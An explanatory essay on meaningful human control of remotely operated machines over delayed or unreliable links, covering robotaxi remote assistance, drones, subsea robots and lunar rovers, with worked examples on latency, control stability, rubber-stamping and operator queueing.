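# Meaningful human control over delayed remote links

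## Remote links and the jobs people do over them

In remote operation, a person controls, assists or supervises a machine in another place over a radio or network link. Surgeons have operated this way on patients in other cities, crews on the ground fly military drones, and pilots on ships steer robots along the seabed. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks now also keep remote staff to help when the software cannot handle a situation. The link carries pictures and other sensor data to the person and instructions back to the machine. It always adds some delay and sometimes drops out. Meaningful human control, a phrase that spread from the debate over autonomous weapons, means roughly that a machine's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands their part in it. Whether anyone can have such control through a poor link depends on how the link affects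 the signals and on the person's job.

### One request, there and back

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an account of the remote staff who support the company's driverless taxis, gives a simple example of a call for help. A car approaches a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern close or shift a lane, and its software cannot confirm which lane is closed. The car sends a question to a remote agent and keeps working on the problem while it waits.

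The agent needs to see the cones. A camera on the car gathers light for a fraction of a second and turns it into a frame. An encoder compresses the frame, since raw video from several cameras would overload a mobile connection. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, put the bandwidth needed for four high-definition cameras at 50 megabits per second or more, even with compression. The frames go by radio to a mast and then through the network to an operations centre, which may be on another continent. A computer there decodes them, and a screen shows them at its next refresh.

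The agent now has live feeds from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the cones came into view. The agent replies that the cones close the left lane or, in a harder case, proposes a path for the car to follow. The reply, a tiny message compared with the video, returns over the network, and software on the car checks it against what the sensors show at that moment. If the reply passes, the software signals the actuators (the motors and hydraulics that turn the wheels and press the brakes), and the car moves into the open lane.

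### What the link does to the picture and the command

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel over the link. One-way latency covers one direction between machine and person, and round-trip latency covers both. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If both directions are equally slow, round-trip latency is about 300 milliseconds for the US centres and 500 for those abroad, not counting the time the person takes to think.

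Latency delays both the picture the operator sees and the commands the operator sends. A car moving at ten metres per second travels a metre and a half during a 150-millisecond video delay, and it travels further before the operator's command arrives. The operator sees the effect of each steering movement only after a full round trip.

The latency figures that companies report can leave out most of the delay. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked developers of automated vehicles how long a person takes to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's input. Interiano (2026), replying for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no figure, arguing that a slow or missing reply to a truck's request should not affect the truck's safety. Waymo's letter reported transmission time and distinguished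 it from the time needed to assign a request, review it and respond. It said the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Jitter is variation in latency from one moment to the next. Frames arrive in clumps, so the video freezes and then jumps ahead. Software can hide this by holding frames in a buffer and showing them at an even pace, but this adds delay. Jitter also affects commands, so two steering corrections sent half a second apart may arrive almost together. A person who has learnt to allow for a fixed delay cannot rely on that skill when the delay keeps changing.

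When bandwidth drops, the link carries less data per second, so the encoder discards more detail and the operator gets a blurred image, fewer frames or fewer camera views. Commands need so little capacity that they usually still get through. The operator can therefore keep giving instructions at the normal pace while relying on a picture that no longer shows a thin cable or a pedestrian in dark clothes.

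Link loss is an interruption long enough that the machine must act without the operator. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that tunnels and overhanging trees are ordinary causes on the road. The last frame may stay on the screen, and a frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one unless the display marks it as old. Commands are lost, or they are delayed and arrive too late. The shuttle company May Mobility says in its letter to the senator that its system guards against late commands by blocking those that have expired.

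### Three remote jobs

How much a fault matters depends on who closes the fast control loop. Many times a second, this loop measures where the machine is, compares that with where it should be, and corrects the difference.

In direct teleoperation, the remote person closes the control loop. Varga and Haidegger's *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* describes a laboratory stand-in for remote surgery. The participant watches three-dimensional video from an endoscope and moves a handle to control an instrument arm at the other end. The task is to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Every correction passes through the participant's eyes and hand, so it crosses the link twice. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies much of the vocabulary of automated driving, calls the same job "remote driving". The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers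 use it inconsistently.

In remote assistance, the machine's own software runs the fast control loop throughout, and the person supplies information or advice when a request comes in. The Waymo agent who looks at the cones has this job. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Motional's letter describes a car that stops, sends its situation and a proposed plan, and waits for an agent to approve the plan or suggest another. An agent can approve a plan without looking at the scene, but has to look at the cones to say which lane they close.

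Supervisory control lies between these two. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while a computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea with William Ferrell in the 1960s, while working on remote manipulators with noticeable signal delays. If the computer at the far end can carry out a whole instruction by itself, the person doesn't have to wait out the delay after every small movement. Waypoint navigation is a simple modern form. The operator of an underwater robot marks points on a map, the robot's controller steers from one to the next, and the operator watches and changes the route if something looks wrong. Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*, count waypoint navigation among the routine functions of commercial control stations,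 but find that direct teleoperation still dominates subsea work.

A supervisor watches continuously, whereas a remote assistant joins when called and leaves when the request is closed. The distinction matters legally. Drawing on Law Commission advice, the British standards body BSI (2023) adopted a definition under which monitoring the road counts as remote driving if the person is watching in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, someone can be a remote driver without touching a control.

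One employee may also do more than one of these jobs in the same session. Tesla's letter describes remote staff who normally advise the car but may take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only when the car is nearly stationary, and can then move it at no more than ten miles per hour. Switching from adviser to driver on the same screen changes how much latency matters.

### What the remote person can know

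People in all three jobs need to know what is going on around the machine. Researchers call this situation awareness, and the most cited definition, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing what is there, such as the cones, a worker and a van behind. Comprehension is understanding what these things mean together, for instance that the worker is waving traffic through. Projection is foreseeing what comes next, such as the van pulling out to pass. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who has not noticed the worker cannot interpret the gesture or predict where the worker will step.

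Mutzenich and colleagues describe cues that a driver in the seat picks up without trying but a remote operator loses. A forward camera gives a weaker sense of depth, because the scene shifts less as the viewpoint moves. Sound comes through poorly, if at all, against the noise of the control room. The operator feels neither acceleration nor the pull of the wheel, which makes speed hard to judge. In rough seas, a ship's crew will often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand to feel how the vessel moves, but a handler on shore cannot feel that motion.

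The field of view shrinks as well. Pilots of underwater robots compare the feed from a single fixed camera to looking through a soda straw. Wide-angle lenses show more, but Abdullah and colleagues note that the distorted image is hard to interpret on a flat screen. A narrow view can also mislead operators about direction. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to look at something, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd.

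Remote staff also have some advantages over a driver in the seat. Laser and radar sensors can pick up what a human driver would miss, and remote staff can replay the last ten seconds. However, each added feed gives them more to read. Their lack of history is harder to make up for. Endsley described situation awareness as accumulating over the course of a mission, and a driver who has been on the road for ten minutes has already built some up. A remote assistant starts with none and has to build all three levels after the request arrives.

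### Passing control, and stopping

A handover happens when the machine passes control to the person, and a takeover when the person takes control on their own initiative. Many researchers use "takeover request" for the alert that starts a handover, which blurs the two. SAE International describes a handover in a car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams but relies on a person who is ready to step in. The car reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the user, who steers around it. The software must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert.

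A handover depends on the software recognising that it needs help. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, puts this first among the safety problems of remote assistance in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A takeover depends on a person who is already watching, and some robotaxi fleets have nobody doing so. Waymo's agents respond to requests and do not monitor cars. Tesla's operators, according to its letter, connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them to it. If the software in these fleets makes a mistake and does not detect it, no remote person is in a position to correct it.

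When the machine can neither continue nor get help, it should enter a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The vehicle may stop in its current lane or take longer to reach the shoulder. Vehicles that run with nobody ready to drive must be able to reach this state by themselves, so it is the usual response to link loss. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if the connection fails during a request for help, while Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

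Stopping is not always safe. Engineers disagree about whether it is acceptable when it leaves a car in a line of traffic. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so designers of large drones program a route for the drone to follow after the link fails. Regulators have not settled the wording either. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a draft amendment to the United Nations rules on automated driving that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

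### In the loop without effect

A person in the loop may have no effect on what the machine does. Their reply may arrive too late or fit a scene that has since changed, or they may approve whatever the machine proposes. The machine may also reject the advice or no longer need it. Waymo told the senator that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered, which is harmless when the software is right. In a post about a power outage that left Waymo cars in need of help, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) speculated that the remote staff may have been able to reach the cars, but that the cars may have rejected everything they recommended. The design Waymo describes does not rule this out.

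According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The companies and Koopman agree on who sent which message but disagree about what counts as control. The companies hold that such an agent only advises, because the software can reject the advice. Koopman's test is whether the remote person's decision can harm other road users, and by that test the agent, who was working from Novi, Michigan, was making a driving decision.

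## When human control counts as meaningful

Is someone who answers a car's question controlling the car? Campaigners first asked a version of this question about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing from a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, compared this promise with Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2011. The doctrine described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. It called letting the drone fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step" and said this could be lawful.

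Article 36 objected that a promise of human control rules out almost nothing, because somebody sets some limits for even the most autonomous weapon. It asked instead for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, and Horowitz and Scharre credit it with the first use of the phrase. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the machine's reason for proposing a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

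Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot, but without knowing anything about the targets or the consequences.

Horowitz and Scharre also warn against setting the requirements for control too high. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be recalled. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they regard the pilot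 as clearly in control. Their own standard requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and trained operators using a weapon designed and tested for control. By the same reasoning, seeing the world only through a machine does not by itself rule out control in remote operation.

Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes give more weight to time in their 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They say a person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and there must be some timely way to intervene afterwards. They accept that "timely" could mean picoseconds in one system and days in another.

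### Tracking and tracing

These proposals list what an operator should have, but they don't explain why having it amounts to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes an explanation from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which requires two conditions.

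One condition for meaningful human control is that the process leading to an action responds to reasons. A person acting through that process would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia may fail this condition if they see that a stranger in the street needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but cannot do it. The process must also be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those decisions, and have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns that way of deciding and cannot blame the coin, but someone acting under brainwashing does not own the process that led to their action.

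Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn each condition into a requirement on the whole system of people and devices:

- Tracking: the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Its designers must be able to demonstrate and verify this, however many devices separate a person from the final effect.
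- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Tracking is a claim about what would happen if things were different. The two philosophers draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. They give the example of an image classifier that reliably separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Snow appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

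Tracing allows responsibility for a harmful event to rest on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the decision to drink before driving. With machines, someone else, such as a designer, may have made the earlier decision.

Satisfying both conditions doesn't make an action good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control and is therefore culpable. Good intentions don't guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of tracing, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

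*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score tracing. Assessors rate each person involved on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of their own moral responsibility. They take the highest rating anyone receives on each aspect, and the lowest of these is the result. This method can miss the gap just described. If the programmers get top marks for understanding the system and the commanders for understanding their moral responsibility, the result can be high even though nobody has both.

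*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out nine principles meant to make the concept usable by engineers in any field. Two are tracking and tracing. Another separates people close to the machine's operation, such as its user, from those further away, such as designers and regulators. Under the other principles, engineers should describe the whole system, including how its parts interact, and use the concept both to design machines and to evaluate those already in service. They should involve the people with a stake in the machine, and make clear which tasks belong to the person and which to the software. Experience should lead to improvements, through redesign or through what operators learn. The last is redundancy, meaning that something else catches a failure.

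Calvert places the remote controller or supervisor on the boundary between the near and distant groups, and suggests that in some systems this person can provide the redundancy. That depends on what the person can see, because an operator who relies on the same cameras as the software is a poor backup when the cameras are at fault.

### What a remote operator needs

For a machine's behaviour to track an operator's reasons, the operator must receive relevant information that is current enough, have time to weigh it, and judge it independently. The resulting command must then reach the machine and change what it does. Tracing also requires the operator to understand the machine and their own part in its behaviour.

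Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain Nozick's theory with a tennis example that also shows why information must be current. A viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee, returns to see Federer win, and switches off. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing Federer's win in the previous year's final. Federer then wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. An operator who sends a car across a junction because a frozen picture shows it empty is in the same position, even if the junction really is empty.

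The safe age of a picture depends on the scene as well as the link. Cones that close a lane will probably still be there in ten seconds, but a pedestrian walking at a metre and a half per second moves three metres in two seconds. The delay that matters runs from when the camera captures the frame until the machine acts on the operator's reply, so it includes the operator's thinking time and the time the reply takes to reach the machine.

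A veto window shorter than the round-trip link delay does not meet the requirement for time at all. Suppose a car announces that it will pull out in 400 milliseconds unless the operator objects, and the link delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction. Even an instant veto reaches the car 100 milliseconds too late, so the operator cannot affect the manoeuvre even though the veto button works. A two-second window would leave the operator 1.5 seconds to notice the announcement, understand it and respond.

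A longer window doesn't solve the problem if the machine acts when the operator doesn't answer. Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle fifteen seconds before the vehicle enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone strikes, killing six noncombatants. If the drone had held its fire until it got an answer, the operator would have missed the opportunity to strike, but a person would still have decided whether to attack. Article 36's demand for a positive action rules out a drone that strikes without an answer. Car designers face the same choice between waiting for approval and proceeding unless someone objects.

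Understanding can fail even when everyone is competent. A remote assistant might approve a path around a parked lorry, assuming that the software will still watch for cyclists, while the engineers have programmed the software to treat an approved path as one a person has checked. Neither the assistant nor the software then checks for cyclists. An agent who is asked only to describe a scene, as in the Austin school bus case, also needs to know which answer will let the car proceed. Presentation matters too. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not.

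Meaningful control also requires commands to take effect, but a delayed link calls for exceptions. The claim in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) that a system which blocks human decisions undermines the core of meaningful control is too strong for such a link. Suppose a remote assistant tells a car to proceed, and a child steps into the road before the message arrives. Software that rejects the command does what the assistant would have wanted, so it tracks their reasons better than software that obeys. Rejecting an order to stop because the software detects no hazard is different, since the assistant may have seen something the software missed and the car would not brake for it.

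Independent judgement is hardest to assess when an approval turns out to be correct. An operator with a live picture and plenty of time approves a path while reading a message on another screen. The path is safe and the car follows it. Nozick's test is to ask what the operator would have done if the path had led into a trench. They would have approved that too, so they were not exercising control, although the log would look the same after a careful check.

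### Rubber-stamping as a measurable failure

A single approval can't show whether the operator was judging the proposal, but a long series can. Rubber-stamping means approving proposals at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong. In the following invented example, two operators each receive the same 1,000 requests, and the machine's proposal is right in 980 of them and wrong in 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
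|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right proposals rejected | 0 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| Approval rate for wrong proposals | 100% | 25% |
| Approval rate for right proposals | 100% | 98% |
| Decisions that were correct | 980 (98%) | 975 (97.5%) |

Only operator B exercises control, because only B's answers depend on whether the machine's proposal is right. B approves right proposals about 73 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Operator A is more accurate, but A's 98 per cent is the machine's own accuracy, and a script that approved everything would match it.

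B stops 15 wrong proposals that A lets through, but needlessly rejects 20 right ones. B's control is therefore better overall if a wrong approval is over a third more harmful than a needless rejection. On the road, a needless rejection may cause a minute's delay and a wrong approval may cause a collision, so B would usually be the better choice.

Counting rejections isn't enough. An operator who rejected 35 requests at random, the same number as B, would on average catch fewer than one of the 20 wrong proposals. The employer has to know which proposals were wrong, and may need to plant some wrong ones. At the error rate in this example, an operator who handles 50 requests a shift sees about one wrong proposal per shift, so a reliable measurement takes weeks.

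The measure doesn't reveal why an operator fails. The operator may not have looked, or may have looked carefully at a picture too blurred to show the fault. In either case, the operator isn't acting as a check on the machine.

### Objections

Trabucco objects that asking only whether the drone's operator had control ignores the developers who set the limits of its behaviour and the planner who authorised its use in that area. Horowitz and Scharre note that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. People control them by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on and supervising them while they run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a controller need not be close to the event in space or time. They suggest that planners could keep a car that handles cyclists badly under meaningful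 control by giving it a separate lane.

Even when an operator lacks control, the designers may have it. If they do, they must understand the machine's behaviour and answer for it, and the company can't also present the operator as a safeguard. But designers decide in advance, and a car often requests help because it is in a situation their rules don't settle. If it then acts on the operator's answer, the operator may be the only person who has judged the actual scene. The designers can keep control by making the car stop in all such cases, although stopping has its own dangers.

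Another objection is that the term adds nothing to existing law. Trabucco finds fault with each of Article 36's three requirements. The law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information about a target. A positive action by a person is control, but it removes the speed that makes autonomy useful. Accountability comes after the attack and doesn't change how the weapon behaves. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone defines it further. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

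The criticism of vagueness is fair, and the five requirements are an attempt to meet it. The charge of repetition is weaker, because Trabucco also says that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, so a rule that did would add something. Article 36 made the same observation in 2013 and gave it as a reason for changing the law. Accountability also matters beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who know they will have to answer for the outcome, because such people have a reason to prevent harm.

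The argument about repetition also depends on the law of armed conflict, which doesn't govern taxis or delivery robots. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) draw on a workshop of researchers and practitioners and conclude that road regulation lags behind automated vehicles, which leaves accountability unclear. A precise standard for control would add more to road regulation than to the law of armed conflict.

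The most troubling objection is that requiring a human operator may mainly provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the term for people who are blamed, and perhaps held legally liable, for something they could not control. A remote operator is an obvious candidate for such blame, since the log will show their name beside an approval.

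Tracing, properly applied, protects the operator. If the operator, through no fault of their own, could not have understood or prevented what happened, responsibility passes to whoever put them in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who has a duty to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do. The pilot must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. For a remote operator, these checks would include finding out the current latency and what the software does with a rejected proposal.

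An employer could still abuse the idea by having operators sign a statement accepting responsibility. This might appear to satisfy the accountability part of tracing, but it wouldn't give operators a live picture or a veto that arrives in time. After an accident, investigators need to establish what the operator could see and how long they had to act, as well as which button they pressed.

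## How delay and waiting use up the time to act

How long an operator has to act depends on the machine's speed and surroundings, and the link is only one of the things that use up that time. The time budget runs from the moment the machine needs help to the last moment at which help can still change the outcome. A remote person can affect the outcome only if:

time budget ≥ image delay + queueing + orienting + deciding + command delay + machine response

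Image delay is the one-way latency from the camera to the operator's screen. Queueing is the wait for a free operator. Orienting is the time the operator needs to build situation awareness, and deciding is the time they need to choose an answer and enter it. Command delay is the one-way latency back to the machine. Machine response is the time from the command's arrival to a change in the machine's motion. If the software is slow to detect that it needs help, it uses up part of the time budget before any of these periods begins.

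### A car and a ship

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its software cannot identify an object in the lane 60 metres ahead. If the car brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop. A command to brake must therefore take effect within the first 36 metres, which the car covers in 2.6 seconds. With a round-trip latency of 500 milliseconds, the car travels about 7 of those metres while signals are in transit.

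Suppose a cargo ship is making 10 knots (5.1 metres per second) towards a vessel anchored two nautical miles ahead, and must begin its turn half a nautical mile before reaching it. Its time budget is nine minutes. The link and machine figures in this table are assumptions.

| | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 2.6 s | 9 min |
| Image delay | 0.25 s | 1 s |
| Command delay | 0.25 s | 1 s |
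| Machine response | 0.3 s | 15 s |
| Left for queueing, orienting and deciding | 1.8 s | 8.7 min |

The ship's link has four times the delay of the car's, yet its operator has almost 300 times as long to think. A link with no delay would give the car's operator only another half second. Slowing the car to 25 km/h helps far more, because it then needs only 6 metres to stop and the operator's time to think grows to 7.8 seconds.

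A machine can take longer to respond to a command than the signal takes to reach it. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, put magnets and sensors on an operator's steering wheel and a research car's steering wheel, and timed the delay between their movements. The median delay was about 770 to 820 milliseconds when the car was moving at roughly 10 km/h, and up to 930 milliseconds when it was parked with its tyres gripping the ground. Most of the delay came from the car's steering motor and its control software.

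Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, use a similar inequality in a scheme for approving ships. The *response deadline* is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The *maximum response time* is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Unattended operation is acceptable only while the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time. They suggest a maximum response time of about twenty minutes for crew who are asleep and one minute for crew who are awake but busy. The ship in the example above could rely on the busy crew but not on the sleeping one.

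The scheme works only if the automation can calculate the deadline for getting help. The ship then alerts the operator, keeps steering while it waits, and goes to a minimal risk condition, such as holding its position, if the deadline passes. Without a calculated deadline, the operator has to guess how long it is safe to look away.

### Why delay makes steering unstable

In direct teleoperation the operator must repeatedly act in time, because each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last one. Suppose a car is weaving from side to side, each full swing takes two seconds, and the round-trip latency is half a second, or a quarter of a swing. The operator sees the car at its furthest left and steers right. By the time the correction takes effect, the car is back at the centre and moving right, so the correction pushes it further to the right. Engineers call this shift between a motion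 and the response to it *phase lag*. The lag grows with the delay and with the speed of the swing, since the same delay is a larger fraction of a faster swing.

A simple model shows what the operator can do about it. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose the operator steers so that the car moves back at a speed proportional to the distance on the screen:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

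T is the round-trip delay, and k is the gain, which measures how strongly the operator corrects a given error. The car settles only if k × T is less than π/2, about 1.57, and it returns to the centre without overshooting only if k × T is no more than about 0.37. With a delay of half a second, the gain must stay below 3.1 per second to avoid growing oscillations and at or below 0.74 to avoid any overshoot. At a gain of 0.74, a car one metre off centre moves back at no more than 74 centimetres per second. Doubling the delay halves both limits on the gain.

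A real car is harder to control because the operator's reaction time adds to T and steering changes the car's heading before its position. Jitter makes it harder still, because the operator has to choose a gain low enough for the longest likely delay.

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested an automatic lane-keeping controller in a driving simulator. The controller received delayed camera images, sent back delayed steering commands and aimed for 30 km/h. They ran it 30 times under each of six conditions. The equipment added about 62 milliseconds to the images and 10 to the commands, on top of the delays in the table.

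| Added image delay | Added command delay | Runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

The steepest fall in the table is between 75 and 150 milliseconds, although Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225. Phase-lag reasoning also predicts that only the total delay matters, not how it is divided between images and commands. The results fit this prediction, with 11 and 9 runs out of 30 finished in the two conditions with 225 milliseconds of added delay.

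The controller kept the same settings throughout, but a person who notices the car weaving can slow down and steer more gently. The thresholds therefore apply to this controller, and only experiments with people can show how much delay human drivers tolerate.

### Old answers to new scenes

Supervisory control and remote assistance avoid this instability because the fast control loop doesn't cross the link. A half-second delay in the instruction "use the left lane" doesn't make the car weave, but the instruction may no longer be right when it arrives.

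Waiting in a queue uses up the time available to act but doesn't make the picture older, because the car can keep sending video while its request waits. The picture begins to age once the person relies on it. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions whose safe answer can change between asking and acting. The answer to "Can I enter the intersection before the pedestrian reaches the crosswalk?" may change from "proceed" to "stop", and the answer to "Is it safe to pass the parked truck now?" may change from "pass" to "hold".

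One proposed remedy is to show the operator a map of where a collision would be likely after the expected delay. In simulated right turns across the path of another car, a simulated operator who ignored the delay crashed in 81 per cent of trials at 200 milliseconds and 97 per cent at 400. One who used the map crashed in 9 per cent at 200 milliseconds and 73 per cent at 400. The high rates reflect scenarios designed around a traffic conflict, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real cars would crash. Allowing for delay helps less as the delay grows, because the other car's future position becomes harder to predict. Even the longest delay in these trials was far shorter than the time a person needs to read and answer a question.

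An instruction can also change meaning during the delay. *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) describes a test in which an operator asks a robot for "the fruit next to the phone" and someone then moves the phone. The robot's software labels each camera frame with its time and latency so it can work out which fruit the operator meant. The test used delays of a quarter of a second to five seconds. Software on a car would need the picture the operator saw to interpret the instruction, and the current one to check whether following it is still safe.

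### Waiting for a free person

Waiting in the queue for an operator can take far longer than the link delay. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop in unhelpful places, mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Suppose such a team serves 3,000 vehicles and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. Each operator can then handle 120 requests an hour, and the team can handle 8,400. The handling time and the request rates below are assumptions, as companies publish little about either.

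| Requests per vehicle per hour | Total per hour | Share of capacity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 36% | Almost no waiting |
| 2.7 | 8,100 | 96% | Average wait of about 8 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 143% | Backlog grows by 3,600 every hour |

The middle row uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around 30 seconds. Although the team still has some spare capacity, the average wait is three times the car's time budget in the earlier example. In the last row, a request that arrives after one hour waits about 26 minutes. The real backlog would grow more slowly because some cars would solve the problem themselves and withdraw their requests, as Waymo's often do.

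Handling time matters as much as the request rate. If an unfamiliar situation takes a minute to understand, capacity halves to 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. A queue can also weaken agents' judgement, even when every answer arrives in time, because they may look less carefully to get through it. To keep up with four requests per vehicle per hour, they would have to cut their average handling time from 30 seconds to 21, and much of the saving would probably come from the time they spend examining the scene.

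The least realistic assumption is that requests arrive independently. A power cut like the one in San Francisco can make many cars ask for help at once. If 500 requests reach 70 idle agents together, the last ten wait three and a half minutes, even though the team could easily handle 500 requests spread over an hour. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models this problem using data on New York taxis and Cruise's driverless cars. It finds that once a fleet reaches 1,000 vehicles, preparing for batches of up to 500 takes at most one operator per vehicle. That is a small saving for companies that hope to have one person look after many cars.

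*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which the authorities stop vehicles across a large area, in a country where all driving is automated. It compares 147,000 simultaneous requests for help with 19,072 remote drivers in the whole United States, or nearly eight requests per driver. A fleet that cannot staff for such a peak needs vehicles that can wait safely for help.

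### The Moon and Mars

Better equipment can shorten many delays on Earth, but it cannot make a radio signal travel faster than light. The Moon is about 384,500 kilometres away, so a signal takes at least 2.6 seconds to get there and back. Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* reports that the contractor Lunar Outpost plans to drive its rover from Earth in real time. The rover will probably be empty on those drives, because crews who rode in a remotely driven rover in simulations found it "scary".

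In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024) had people drive a simulated NASA rover over a model of the Moon's south pole. Eight operators drove with no delay and with a four-second round-trip delay. In a later study, two operators drove with delays of six and eight seconds. Average speed fell from 3.24 km/h with no delay to 2.56 km/h at four seconds, 2.03 km/h at six and 1.76 km/h at eight. Operators also braked more and reported a heavier workload.

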